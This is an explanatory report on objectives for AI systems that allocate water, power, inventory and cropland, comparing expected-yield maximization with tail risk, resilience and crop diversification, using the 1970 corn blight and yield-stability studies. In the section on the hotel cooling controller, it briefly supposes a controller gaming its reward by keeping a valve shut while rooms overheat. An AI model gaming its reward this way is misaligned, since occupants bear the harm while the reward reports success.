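# Expected value and resilience when AI systems allocate physical resources

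## What is an AI system choosing when it maximizes expected yield?

Software now makes many decisions about physical resources: how much water a crop gets, which power plants run, how many boxes of a product go to each warehouse. Whoever builds such software has to give it an objective, a quantity to maximize or minimize, and most builders choose an average. For a farm the obvious choice is expected yield. This is the expected value, or mean, of the harvest: the sum of every harvest the season could bring, each multiplied by its probability. The plan with the highest expected yield would produce the most grain if a farmer could run the same season a thousand times and pool the harvests. But a farmer gets one season at a time, and can't make up for a poor harvest with the better ones that might have happened.

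### The systems and their objectives

Numerical optimizers are the oldest kind of system that does this work. Engineers write equations for the plant or network and its limits, and a solver searches for the best plan within those limits. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, runs a large one. On 5 December 2025 it switched to a version that chooses, in one calculation, which generators and batteries will meet demand and which will stand by as reserve. That day, ERCOT (2025) forecast savings of more than $1 billion a year, while a fact sheet from the same month, ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025), cites a forecast of $2.5 to $6.4 billion. Four months later, Drake's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (2026) reported that the change was bringing the expected benefits and that some parameters still needed refining.

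A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trying actions, often in a simulation, and training strengthens whichever ones raise a numerical reward. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Alibaba uses to restock its warehouses. By October 2025 it was setting orders for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its objective combines two averages, the share of days that end with a product sold out and the time a unit sits in the warehouse before it sells. In one round of tests, Alibaba treated a 1% cut in sold-out days as worth about two days less in storage.

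The results were good by that measure. Alibaba extended the controller to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones in April 2025, then compared that month with a simulation of its older ordering methods. Storage time was one day shorter for imports and two days shorter for domestic products than in the simulation, with no distinguishable change in the sold-out rate. But the average sold-out rate is the same whether a hundred products run out on a hundred different days or all on one day. Shorter storage also means less spare inventory for a month very different from that April.

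In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel. Its reward penalizes rooms that drift from their target temperature, energy use above a target, moving the valve and holding it open. They deliberately left out a bonus for using less energy than the target, because the controller could then earn reward by keeping a valve shut while the rooms overheated. The controller still runs in "shadow" mode on 104 units, logging advice that nobody carries out. Field evidence for such controllers is thin in general. For commercial cooling, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts two live experiments and no broad, lasting rollout.

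In farming, the clearest statement of an objective comes from a Dutch greenhouse trial. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026) described the planned trial, with one compartment of cucumbers under an AI algorithm, one under a "digital twin" (a running simulation of the crop and its climate) and one under human experts. All three aimed to maximize net profit, counted as the value of the harvest minus the cost of electricity, gas and carbon dioxide. The AI algorithm had learned from thousands of simulated crops. After the trial ended in May 2026, Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II* reported that the digital twin had controlled climate and water effectively and that the experts' compartment had produced to plan, but it gave no result for the AI algorithm. In the next trial, in 2027, the digital twin will advise growers, who will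 stay in control. Outdoors, the review *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato* describes a reinforcement-learning irrigation scheduler that used 55% less water than manual irrigation over a 56-day test, which was long enough to measure water use but far too short to include many bad years.

The newest AI systems used in farming are language-model agents, which are large language models that repeatedly observe a situation and choose what to do in it. So far, their farms are tiny. In Boise, Idaho, a developer has put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of watering tomato plants. According to Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*, it works from soil moisture, leaf temperature and a camera. Xu (2026), in *Can AI Grow Corn?*, profiles "Farmer Fred", an agent built on Claude Code that emails farmers and landowners to get sweet corn grown and sold. By spring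 2026 the seeds had been planted, and three people held the real authority. Fred's objective is a written constitution that emphasizes regenerative agriculture and sustainable practices. These terms don't specify how much weight to give this year's corn relative to the state of the soil in ten years, so the model has to decide case by case.

### Two crops and 350 tonnes

Mean yield doesn't measure how often a harvest falls short of what is needed. For example, a manager has 100 hectares and needs 350 tonnes a year to feed a herd. Crop A yields 10 tonnes per hectare in nine years out of ten and nothing in the tenth. Crop B yields 8 tonnes per hectare in nine years out of ten and 3 in the tenth. The two crops' bad years are independent.

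Planting only A has a mean of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 tonnes. Planting only B has a mean of 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 300 = 750 tonnes. With 50 hectares of each there are four possible years:

| What happens | Probability | Harvest from 50 ha of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both crops do well | 81% | 900 t |
| Only A fails | 9% | 400 t |
| Only B fails | 9% | 650 t |
| Both fail | 1% | 150 t |

The mean of the split is 825 tonnes, and the harvest falls below 350 only when both crops fail.

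| Plan | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst harvest | Chance of less than 350 t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All A | 900 t | 300 t | 0 t | 10% |
| All B | 750 t | 150 t | 300 t | 10% |
| Half and half | 825 t | 168 t | 150 t | 1% |

A system that maximizes expected yield plants all 100 hectares with A. Every hectare moved from B to A adds the same 1.5 tonnes to the mean, so the mean is highest when no B is left. This calculation does not include the manager's 350 tonnes. Over ten years, the all-A plan has a 65% chance of at least one shortfall, compared with a little under 10% for the split.

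A steady harvest can still miss the target. Crop B alone has the smallest spread of the three plans, but it misses the target exactly as often as A does, because its bad year brings 300 tonnes and the manager needs 350. Spread is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation, which is easier to read because it is in tonnes. Neither measure shows where the tail, the rare and worst part of the range of outcomes, lies relative to the need, which is what matters here. Variance also rises with unusually good years, just as it does with bad ones.

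The split's worst harvest is 150 tonnes, half of B's worst, so a manager who could buy in 50 tonnes of feed but not 200 might reasonably prefer B. The split's 1% chance of a shortfall also depends on the two crops failing independently. If one drought ruins both crops in the same years, the split brings in 150 tonnes about one year in ten, and the chance of a shortfall is back at 10%.

Farmers also apply extra water and fertilizer as insurance when they don't know what their plants need. *AI Could Help Farmers Cut Inputs, But Affordability is Key* (Printz, 2026) describes Topraq, a company whose AI recommends irrigation and fertilizer so that growers can stop applying the extra. The company says that in one Turkish mandarin orchard, nitrogen use fell by 72% and the trees carried more fruit. If the company's sensors remove the uncertainty, the extra fertilizer was wasted. If they remove only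 part of it, some of the extra was protecting the grower, as crop B does in the example. A good season in one orchard isn't enough for a grower to know which is true.

### When the odds are wrong

These figures all assume that the manager knows the probabilities. Suppose crop A actually fails one year in five, perhaps because the records come from a more favorable climate. The mean of the all-A plan drops to 800 tonnes, which still beats the split (775) and B (750), so even a system with the corrected odds would keep planting only A. It would switch only if A failed more than one year in four. The chance of a shortfall doubles from 10% to 20% under all-A and from 1% to 2% under the split.

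Engineers call this second property robustness, meaning acceptable performance across many conditions, including ones that the model of the world got wrong. A plan can have a safe tail according to the model and still risk severe losses in the field if the model has the wrong probabilities for rare events. Those probabilities are the hardest to estimate because there are so few rare events to count.

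### Two meanings of resilience

Every year starts afresh in the two-crop example, but on a real farm soil, stored water and debts carry over, and a bad year can do damage that the next good year doesn't repair. Resilience concerns such lasting effects, though the word has two established meanings.

The distinction goes back to Holling (1973). *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* defined "stability" as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, with faster return and less fluctuation meaning greater stability. It defined "resilience" as the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among the system's parts. Other researchers later used "resilience" for speed of return as well, so Holling (1996) gave the two senses separate names in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance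 and speed of return, while ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different regime.

A ball in a valley illustrates the difference. Steep sides bring the ball back quickly after a nudge, but if the valley is also shallow, a modest push can send the ball over the ridge into the next valley. Holling's 1973 paper describes a small crater lake in Italy that crossed such a ridge. The lake's productivity stayed low and roughly constant for well over a thousand years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which altered the flow of water, and the lake rapidly became a different, nutrient-rich system.

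Holling's best-known example shows that a system can be resilient without being stable. The spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, is very rare for decades and then, after a run of dry years, multiplies and kills most of the mature balsam fir. When Holling wrote, there had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest is far from constant, but these swings keep the whole community going, because fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks and the outbreaks let them back in. Holling called the forest highly unstable and, for that very reason, enormously resilient.

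Management that makes yields higher and steadier can also make land less resilient, and this is the case that matters most for anyone who sets an objective. Wild herds used to graze the semiarid grasslands of east and south Africa in short, heavy bursts, which kept a balance between productive grasses that suffer in drought and deep-rooted grasses that survive it. Ranchers replaced the bursts with moderate, constant grazing. In Holling's account, the productive grasses then won out and the land yielded more in the short term, but a drought could now tip it into shrubland, a change that may be practically irreversible. For years, the records of such a ranch would look like success, with a higher average yield and less variation.

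Holling concluded from cases like this one that making a living system less variable inevitably reduces its resilience. His evidence, a set of case histories and a comparison of the body temperatures that different animals can survive, is limited for so general a claim. He also gave a counterexample himself. Birds and mammals hold their temperature within a narrow band, close to the lethal limit, and have done very well. A thin margin can last if something reliable defends it. It is still true that neither a high average yield nor a steady one is evidence of resilience in Holling's sense, which is the capacity to absorb a shock and recover function without shifting into a worse lasting state.

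The manager with 100 hectares has to decide how much average yield to give up for a lower risk of a very bad year, and how to express that decision in an objective that an AI system will optimize exactly as written. The even split reduces average yield by 75 tonnes a year and cuts the chance of a shortfall from 10% to 1%. Planting 56 hectares of A and 44 of B would cut the risk by the same amount but reduce average yield by 66 tonnes. Whether the lower risk is worth the lost yield depends on what happens to the herd below 350 tonnes, which no yield model includes. To express the decision in the objective, the manager could count each extra tonne as worth less than the one before (a concave utility), cap the probability of falling short (a chance constraint), or score each plan by its average result in the worst tenth of years (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). Each of these would lead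 to a different planting plan on some farms, and none of them protects the soil unless the model includes it.

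## What have high-yield monocultures gained and risked?

Farmers and plant breeders pursued higher average yields for decades before any AI system did, and they succeeded. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's farmers harvested about 1.4 tonnes of cereals per hectare in 1961 and more than 4 tonnes in the early 2020s. Output more than tripled on an area that grew by less than a sixth. The breeder Duvick reported in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* that US maize yields rose by an average of 3% a year over about fifty years. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* credits better varieties with about half of the yield gains in four major US crops. Fertilizer and better control of weeds and pests also contributed.

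The amount of land this spared is harder to estimate. At 1961 yields, today's cereal harvest would need about three times the area, or well over a billion extra hectares, but farmers would never have plowed all that land, because food would have cost more and people would have bought less. *Green Revolution research saved an estimated 18 to 27 million hectares from being brought into agricultural production* (Stevenson et al., 2013) allows for prices and trade, and its estimate is far smaller, partly because it covers only the improved cereal varieties that farmers in developing countries adopted after 1965. Sparing even that much land is a large benefit, and the extra food was a larger one. Duvick estimated that in 1980 Iowa's ten million hectares of crops fed the state's three million people and left enough for export to feed more than 300 million others.

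Most of those hectares were planted with uniform rows of maize or soybeans. This is monoculture, which means growing one crop, or one genetic type of it, over a large area or year after year. It lets farmers plant the best variety everywhere, but anything that harms that variety can harm the whole crop at once.

### The corn blight of 1970

The standard example is the southern corn leaf blight, which began with a way of saving labor. Hybrid corn seed comes from a cross between two inbred lines grown side by side. Crews had to pull the tassels, or male flowers, off the seed-bearing line so that it wouldn't fertilize itself. This work once employed an estimated 125,000 people in the United States. Breeders then found corn with a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which kept it from producing viable pollen. The trait is inherited through the mother plant, outside the cell's nucleus.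 Seed companies that bred it into their seed-bearing lines no longer needed the crews. Several other kinds of male sterility existed, but according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, the Texas kind became popular because it didn't break down in hot weather.

By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of US corn carried the same cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. The crop still seemed varied because companies sold many hybrids with different genes in the nucleus.

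The fungus that causes the blight had been a minor problem in the United States. A new form of it, race T, makes a toxin that attacks only certain plants. In Texas-cytoplasm corn, the gene that stops pollen from forming also produces a protein in the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy. The toxin binds to this protein and makes the mitochondria leak. When breeders gave the crop the trait they wanted, they therefore unavoidably gave it the weakness too. *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* (Condon, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) reports that the toxin's genes are present in ancestral species of the fungus, which suggests that the genes are far older than the corn.

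In February 1970, growers near Belle Glade in southern Florida reported the disease. Doyle (2001), in *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President*, traces its spread into Alabama and Mississippi in May and then toward the Corn Belt, where farmers had already planted. The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days, and wind carried its spores. By late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Bauer stresses that the epidemic needed a susceptible crop, a virulent fungus and warm, damp weather to become widespread.

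The July 1 forecast for the national yield was 83.1 bushels per acre (5.2 tonnes per hectare), but farmers harvested 71.7, about 14% less. Bauer puts the lost production at about 700 million bushels (18 million tonnes) and attributes part of it to drought. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) gives a loss of about 16%, worth about $8 billion in current dollars.

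The damage from the 1970 corn blight was very uneven. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) projected each county's yield from its trend over the previous twenty years and compared this with the actual harvest. National production was about 15% below the projection. Shortfalls were largest in the southeast, at roughly 40 to 50% in the Florida counties that had data. Doyle reports that some southern states lost more than half their corn. Yields in the northern and western Corn Belt were normal or good.

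*Blight is right* (2012) compares US corn yields with their rising trend and shows that they fell further below it in the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 than in the blight of 1970. This comparison is a useful check on the more dramatic accounts of the blight. But in 1970, drought slowed the fungus in the western Corn Belt, where much of the crop was just as susceptible. The 15% loss therefore occurred even though a large part of the exposed crop escaped.

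### Warnings and recovery

Balint-Kurti and Pataky call the epidemic an unlucky consequence of a useful advance, rejecting the usual account that breeders made a grievous error. The early history partly supports them. In 1962 and 1965, breeders in the Philippines reported heavy damage to corn with Texas cytoplasm. The Illinois plant pathologist Arthur Hooker tested the same inbred lines in 1963 and found that the cytoplasm made no difference. His tests were sensible, but they couldn't reveal the danger because the fungus in them wasn't race T, which hadn't yet reached Illinois.

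The industry's response to the evidence from Wisconsin is harder to excuse. The University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) includes recollections from Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist who investigated a different fungal disease, yellow leaf blight, in the late 1960s. Worf and a colleague planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only the lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. In the fall of 1968, Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites, but the chief distributor of inbred seed attacked the advice. One company, Funk Brothers, switched back to an older kind of hybrid at about that time, after noticing that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and mild blights. The industry had evidence in 1968 that most of the national crop shared a weakness, although nobody could have put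 a probability on race T.

Recovery was fast because the remedy already existed. Seed companies went back to normal cytoplasm and hand detasseling, and they grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. By the spring of 1971 they had enough new resistant seed for about 23% of the crop, by Doyle's figures. Shike puts it at about half, counting partly resistant seed. Companies sold susceptible seed in the cooler and drier states that the blight had spared.

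The 1971 harvest set a record for yield, though Bauer gives most of the credit to the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July slowed the fungus. Even so, about 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infections. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone. The United States also had surplus corn in storage when the epidemic began, and other grains to feed to livestock. The biologist Garrison Wilkes pointed out that the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

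### How uniform were the other crops?

The epidemic prompted the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), which looked for the same danger elsewhere. In a passage that Doyle quotes, it called most crops "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable." Its survey of 1969 plantings showed how few varieties covered most of the land:

| US crop, 1969 | Leading varieties | Share of the crop's area |
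| --- | --- | --- |
| Peas | 2 | 96% |
| Potatoes | 4 | 72% |
| Maize | 6 (inbred parent lines) | 71% |
| Sweet potatoes | 1 | 69% |
| Soybeans | 6 | 56% |
| Wheat | 9 | 50% |

These shares are only a rough guide to risk. The National Academies' later review explains that uniformity is harmful when the shared trait is a weakness, and that a varied population can also share a weakness. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but nearly all of them were susceptible to chestnut blight, which virtually destroyed the species. Corn in 1970 was a milder case, in which many different hybrids shared one gene.

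The council's warning about dry beans proved correct. Adams, who helped write it, later scored the similarity of each state's bean varieties, weighted by the area they covered, and ranked pinto beans as the class at greatest risk. Within five growing seasons, a fungal rust epidemic cut pinto bean yields by 25 to 50% in Colorado and Wyoming, the two states that Adams's index had ranked highest. Most growers had kept planting susceptible varieties until the rust arrived, and several years later these varieties still covered 40% of the pinto bean land in part of the region.

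Duvick, who worked for the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, argued that the danger was manageable. In 1981 Duvick surveyed the leaders of 125 US breeding programs, and 101 replied. The six leading inbred lines of maize had fallen from 71% of the area to 43%, and farmers had replaced nearly all the leading 1970 varieties of maize and other crops. Duvick called this turnover "genetic diversity in time," since a disease that adapts to one variety soon faces another. Breeders also had 7,642 maize varieties in advanced trials, in which they could look for resistance to a new disease.

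This is a good answer for US maize, and the recovery of 1971 and 1972 supports it. But it depends on having a large breeding industry and a year or two of slack. South Korea had planted about 76% of its rice land with new high-yielding varieties by 1978. The next year, cold weather and blast, a fungal disease, caused heavy losses and hit these varieties harder than the traditional ones. By 1988 the new varieties covered only 20% of the rice land. The National Academies doubted that breeding programs in developing countries could react as quickly as US maize breeders had.

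### Measuring yield stability

Whether high-yield farming is generally less stable depends heavily on how researchers measure stability. Yield stability means how little yield varies from year to year. Researchers usually report the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. A field that averages 5 tonnes with a standard deviation of 1 tonne has a CV of 20%. When yields are rising, researchers first subtract the trend, because steady improvement would otherwise count as instability.

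The CV seems to put high and low yields on an equal footing, but it does so only if the standard deviation grows in exact proportion to the mean. In most crop data it grows more slowly. The relationship follows a pattern called Taylor's power law:

log(variance) = a + b × log(mean)

If b equals 2, the standard deviation is proportional to the mean and the CV is a fair comparison. If b is below 2, higher-yielding crops automatically have lower CVs. *Grain legume yields are as stable as other spring crops* (Reckling, Döring and colleagues, 2018) estimated b at 1.24, using 471 eight-year stretches of data from long-term field experiments in Britain, Sweden and Germany. A crop with twice the mean yield would then have a standard deviation about 54% larger and a CV about 23% smaller because of its higher yield alone.

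Reckling and colleagues corrected for this with an adjusted CV. It amounts to multiplying the ordinary CV by (mean ÷ typical mean) raised to the power 1 − b/2, which here is 0.38. The "typical mean" is the geometric average across the whole dataset. Low-yielding crops get a lower figure than before and high-yielding crops get a higher one:

| Crop group | Ordinary CV | Adjusted CV |
| --- | --- | --- |
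| Autumn-sown cereals | 19% | 19% |
| Spring-sown cereals | 28% | 27% |
| Grain legumes (peas, faba beans, lupins) | 38% | 30% |
| Other spring-sown broad-leaved crops (potatoes, sugar beet) | 27% | 35% |

Farmers in Europe have long avoided grain legumes, partly because of the crops' reputation for unreliable yields. Grain legumes are the least stable group in the table by the ordinary coefficient of variation, but after the adjustment they are more stable than potatoes and sugar beet and only slightly less stable than spring cereals.

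The adjusted figure is better for comparing crops, but neither figure shows whether people will have enough to eat. Suppose an old variety averages 2 tonnes per hectare with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a modern one averages 6 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The modern variety's CV is lower (15% against 20%), but its swings in tonnes are more than twice as large. In a bad year, two standard deviations below the mean, it still yields 4.2 tonnes, more than double the old variety's average. A family that needs 2 tonnes is much safer with the modern variety, but a country whose population and livestock have grown to depend on 6 tonnes has to find the missing 1.8 elsewhere.

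### Is high-yield farming more variable?

Early evidence suggested that cereal production became less stable as high-yielding varieties spread. Hazell (1984), in *Sources of Increased Instability in Indian and U.S. Cereal Production*, examined state-level records from this period and found that in both countries the standard deviation of production had grown by a larger proportion than production itself. The variance of a national total is the sum of each state's variance plus the covariances, which measure how far the states' good and bad years coincide. Hazell traced much of the increase in variance to the covariances. Yields had become more variable, and a poor harvest in one state was less likely than before to coincide with a good one elsewhere.

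Correlation between regions can make national harvests much more variable. If ten equal regions each have a CV of 20% and their harvests are independent, the national CV is 6.3%, because good years in some regions mostly offset bad years in others. If the correlation between every pair of regions rises to 0.3, the national CV is 12.2%, even though no single region's harvest has become more variable. Hazell listed possible causes, including more variable prices, the new technologies and a narrower genetic base, but the method could not separate them. Shared seed can synchronize harvests, and so can a price change that leads every farmer to cut back on fertilizer in the same year.

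In *Sources of increased variability in world cereal production since the 1960s* (1985), Hazell found the same more-than-proportional increase for the world as a whole. But yields had risen enough that each trough in world cereal output was higher than all the earlier ones, as Hazell noted in *Changing Patterns of Variability in Cereal Prices and Production*, even though the chance of falling far below the trend had increased.

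Later work on a longer period suggests the opposite. *Impacts of International Research on Intertemporal Yield Stability in Wheat and Maize* (Gollin, 2006) compared national yields in developing countries over about forty years with the spread of modern varieties. After removing the trend, Gollin found that wheat and maize yields had become less variable relative to their level. This decline in variability was associated with modern varieties even after accounting for irrigation and other inputs. Because the data are national, the association could still reflect better roads, advice or credit in the countries that adopted modern varieties fastest.

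Hazell and Gollin disagree about the direction of change, partly because they measured different things. Hazell's Indian and US data cover the first years of the new varieties and describe total production, which also depends on how much land farmers plant. Gollin's data describe yields in individual countries. Yields can become steadier within most countries while harvests in different places become more synchronized. Most studies of India alone find that instability rose in the early period, but a few find a slight decline. Gollin's evidence is stronger for wheat and maize over the longer run, and it suggests that modern varieties have reduced ordinary year-to-year variation relative to the mean.

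Drought in the US Midwest is an important exception. *Greater Sensitivity to Drought Accompanies Maize Yield Increase in the U.S. Midwest* (Lobell et al., 2014) used field-level records from 1995 to 2012. Maize yields rose under every level of drought stress, so a dry year at the end of the period still produced more than a similar year at the start. But yields rose less in dry conditions than in good ones, so the loss from a given level of dryness in the air grew. The paper attributes this to denser planting. Breeders had made individual plants more tolerant of drought, and farmers used the extra tolerance to fit more plants into each field. Anyone maximizing expected yield would have done the same, because it raised the average, but it left the field as a whole more sensitive to drought.

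Yields aren't necessarily steadier on farms that use fewer purchased inputs. *A global meta-analysis of yield stability in organic and conservation agriculture* (Knapp and van der Heijden, 2018) used 2,896 comparisons from 193 studies and found that organic yields were 15% less stable than conventional ones per unit of yield. Some of that gap comes from dividing by yield, because organic yields are also lower. With the slope that Reckling and colleagues estimated, a crop yielding a fifth less would have a CV about 9% higher for that reason alone. The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences in nutrient supply and pest control. Green manure (crops grown to be plowed in) and more fertilizer narrowed the gap. Farming without plowing made no difference to stability.

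The climate in which these yields were recorded is also changing. *Climate change increases the interannual variance of summer crop yields globally through changes in temperature and water supply* (Proctor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each degree of warming raises the year-to-year variability of yields by about 7% for maize, 10% for sorghum and 19% for soybeans. A variety that looks steady in the historical data may therefore be less steady in the seasons a manager is planning for.

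### Rare shared failures

These studies describe ordinary variation, which comes mainly from weather and which irrigation, fertilizer and better varieties can reduce. None of them measures the risk that the blight exposed, which is that most of a crop can fail at once. Such failures are too rare to have much effect on a standard deviation, and many records don't contain one.

For example, suppose that one country's grain harvest has a standard deviation of 8% of its mean. A second country has adopted a single high-yield variety, which cuts ordinary variation to 7% but carries a 1% chance each year of a disease that destroys 40% of the crop. The disease raises the second country's overall standard deviation to 8.05%, almost the same as the first country's. It lowers the average harvest by only 0.4%, which a slightly higher yield in normal years would more than offset. A twenty-year record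 has an 82% chance of containing no outbreak. In that case the second country's harvest looks steadier than the first's, and an optimizer fitted to the record would select the single variety even if its objective penalized variance.

A longer record would help, but a manager can also measure exposure directly, as the share of the crop with the same possible weakness. In test plots sown with mixtures of normal and Texas-cytoplasm corn, yield losses were proportional to the share of Texas plants. If that held nationally, and a fifth of US corn had carried the cytoplasm in 1970, a 15% loss would have been between 3 and 4%. But seed companies would have had to pay crews to detassel most of their fields every summer, as they did after 1971 anyway.

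## Does diversification prevent bad years, and what does it cost?

A farmer who divides land among several crops or plots hopes that good yields on some will offset bad yields on others in the same year. How much this helps depends on the number of plots and on how closely their yields move together. That second factor is usually measured by the correlation r, which is 0 when two plots' yields are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together.

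Take n equal plots, each with the same mean yield and the same standard deviation s, and with correlation r between every pair. The variance of the total harvest is n × s² for the plots taken singly, plus r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of matching one plot with another. Dividing by n² turns the total into an average per plot:

variance of the average = s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

Adding plots shrinks 1/n toward zero but does nothing to r. However many plots the farmer has, the standard deviation can't fall below s × √r. With s at 20% of the mean, the standard deviation of the average is:

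| Number of plots | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 15.5% | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 15.5% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 9.8% | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 8.9% | 14.1% | 17.9% |

Two plots with uncorrelated yields give as steady a total harvest, relative to its size, as an unlimited number of plots whose yields have a correlation of 0.5. A farmer with five plots correlated at 0.5 gains only one more percentage point by expanding to twenty, and would gain much more by adding one plot that fails in different years.

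The manager with 100 hectares faces the same problem. Planting half the land with crop A and half with crop B yields less than 350 tonnes only when both crops fail. Each fails one year in ten, so the chance of both failing in the same year is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is now the correlation between their failures. That chance is 1% if the failures are unrelated (r = 0), 2.8% at r = 0.2, 5.5% at r = 0.5 and 10% if the crops always fail together (r = 1).

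How well diversification prevents bad years depends more on how correlated yields are in bad years than in ordinary ones, and the two correlations can differ a lot. Two crops may vary independently through twenty years of normal weather and then fail together in a severe drought, much as many corn hybrids did in the 1970 blight. Farms' results can also become correlated because the farms make similar decisions, for instance if they all follow the same AI system's advice.

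### Evidence from countries and regions

Researchers at the University of Minnesota studied the harvests of 176 crops in 91 countries from 1961 to 2010. *Stabilizing food production through crop diversity*, a summary by the US National Science Foundation, reports that countries with some of the lowest crop diversity had a severe food shortage about every eight years, while countries with some of the highest had one about every hundred years. These "shortages" are sharp falls in the national harvest, which a country may be able to cover from stores or imports. Because the record covers only fifty years, the second figure should be read as a rate of about 1% per country per year, compared with about 12% for the countries with low crop diversity.

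The researchers measured each country's crop diversity as "effective diversity", the number of equally common crops that would be as diverse as the country's actual mix. If p is each crop's share of the harvested land, effective diversity is the exponential of −Σ p ln(p). Ten crops that each cover a tenth of the land have an effective diversity of 10, but if one covers 91% and the others 1% each, the effective diversity is only 1.6.

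Mahaut, Violle and Renard (2021), in *Complementary mechanisms stabilize national food production*, asked where the stability of a national harvest comes from, using fifty years of yields for 138 crops. They separated the steadiness of the individual crops from what they call asynchrony:

asynchrony = 1 − (variance of the national yield) ÷ (sum of the crops' standard deviations)²

If the crops are equally large and equally variable, the fraction equals the bracketed term in the formula for plots. Five uncorrelated crops therefore have an asynchrony of 0.8, which falls to 0.4 if the correlation between crops is 0.5.

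Steady main crops and asynchrony both made national harvests steadier, but the steadiness of the main crops had twice the influence. When Mahaut and colleagues counted every crop equally, whatever its area, asynchrony had no significant effect, because a good year for a minor crop can't make up for a bad year for the staple. Variable weather made each crop less steady and made crops fail together, though greater crop diversity largely offset the second effect. Their model explained 87% of the differences in stability between countries, but part of that fit is arithmetic, because the variation in a total always depends on how much its parts vary and how far they move together.

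Crop diversity steadies yields less in small countries. *Larger nations benefit more than smaller nations from the stabilizing effects of crop diversity* (Meng, Yang and Mehrabi, 2024) extended the comparison to 131 countries and to 2020, and concluded that diversifying may not steady national yields everywhere. A likely reason is that a large country grows its crops in several climates, while a single drought can hit every crop in a small country.

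Results within Europe are weaker still. In *Crop diversity effects on temporal agricultural production stability across European regions*, Egli, Schröter and colleagues (2021) compared 161 regions over four ten-year periods. Regions with more diverse crops tended to produce a steadier supply of calories, but the overall effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14), and nitrogen fertilizer had a much stronger effect. The effect of diversity was clearer where farmers had more irrigation. In Spain and Italy, diversity was the strongest predictor of stability that Egli and colleagues tested. In Germany it had no clear effect, which they attributed to farmers growing crops that respond alike to weather and markets or that occupy the fields at the same time of year. *Temporal crop diversity stabilizes agricultural production*, from climatechange.ie, also says that growing more kinds of crops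 isn't enough unless their production varies at different times.

A second German study, *Is the volatility of yields for major crops grown in Germany related to spatial diversification at county level?*, used portfolio theory, the method investors use to combine assets, to find the crop shares that would have minimized the variance of each county's combined yield. Those shares would have cut variance by 24% on average, or standard deviation by about 13%. But in most counties they made the crop mix less diverse, because planting more barley and wheat, the steadiest crops, reduced variance more than combining crops that fluctuate differently.

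Suppose wheat has a standard deviation of 10% and a second crop with the same mean has one of 20%. Moving a little land from wheat to the second crop adds some variance of its own and removes some by averaging. Total variance falls only if the correlation between the crops is less than the steadier crop's standard deviation divided by the other's, which here is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If German crops mostly share their bad years, an AI system that minimizes variance will concentrate on wheat and barley, which leaves the county more exposed to a new wheat disease that isn't in the county's yield records.

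### Evidence from field trials

Apart from the effect of averaging across crops, diversity can also make each crop's own yield steadier. *Landscape and crop diversity contributes to greater yield stability* (Tobajas, Bartomeus and Magrach, 2025) found that in Spain, crops that depend on pollinators had steadier yields where crop diversity was higher. The best evidence for this kind of effect comes from long trials of crop rotation, in which farmers grow different crops on the same field in successive years.

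Gaudin, Tolhurst and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing Crop Diversity Mitigates Weather Variations and Improves Yield Stability*, analyzed 31 years of harvests from a trial at Elora, Ontario. The trial compared continuous corn with six four-year rotations, each with two years of corn, on randomly assigned plots. Every rotation had similar fertilizer and similar pest pressure. Gaudin and colleagues removed the upward trend in yields and then estimated how often each rotation's corn would fall into the worst tenth of all the harvests in the trial (below 7.5 tonnes per hectare) or reach the best tenth (above 11.3 tonnes). On plowed land the results were:

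| Rotation | Mean corn yield | Chance of a very low yield | Chance of a very high yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn every year | 8.2 t/ha | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Corn, corn, soybeans, soybeans | 8.3 t/ha | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Corn, corn, soybeans, wheat | 8.4 t/ha | 12.3% | 7.2% |
| The same, with red clover sown into the wheat | 8.8 t/ha | 9.0% | 13.2% |
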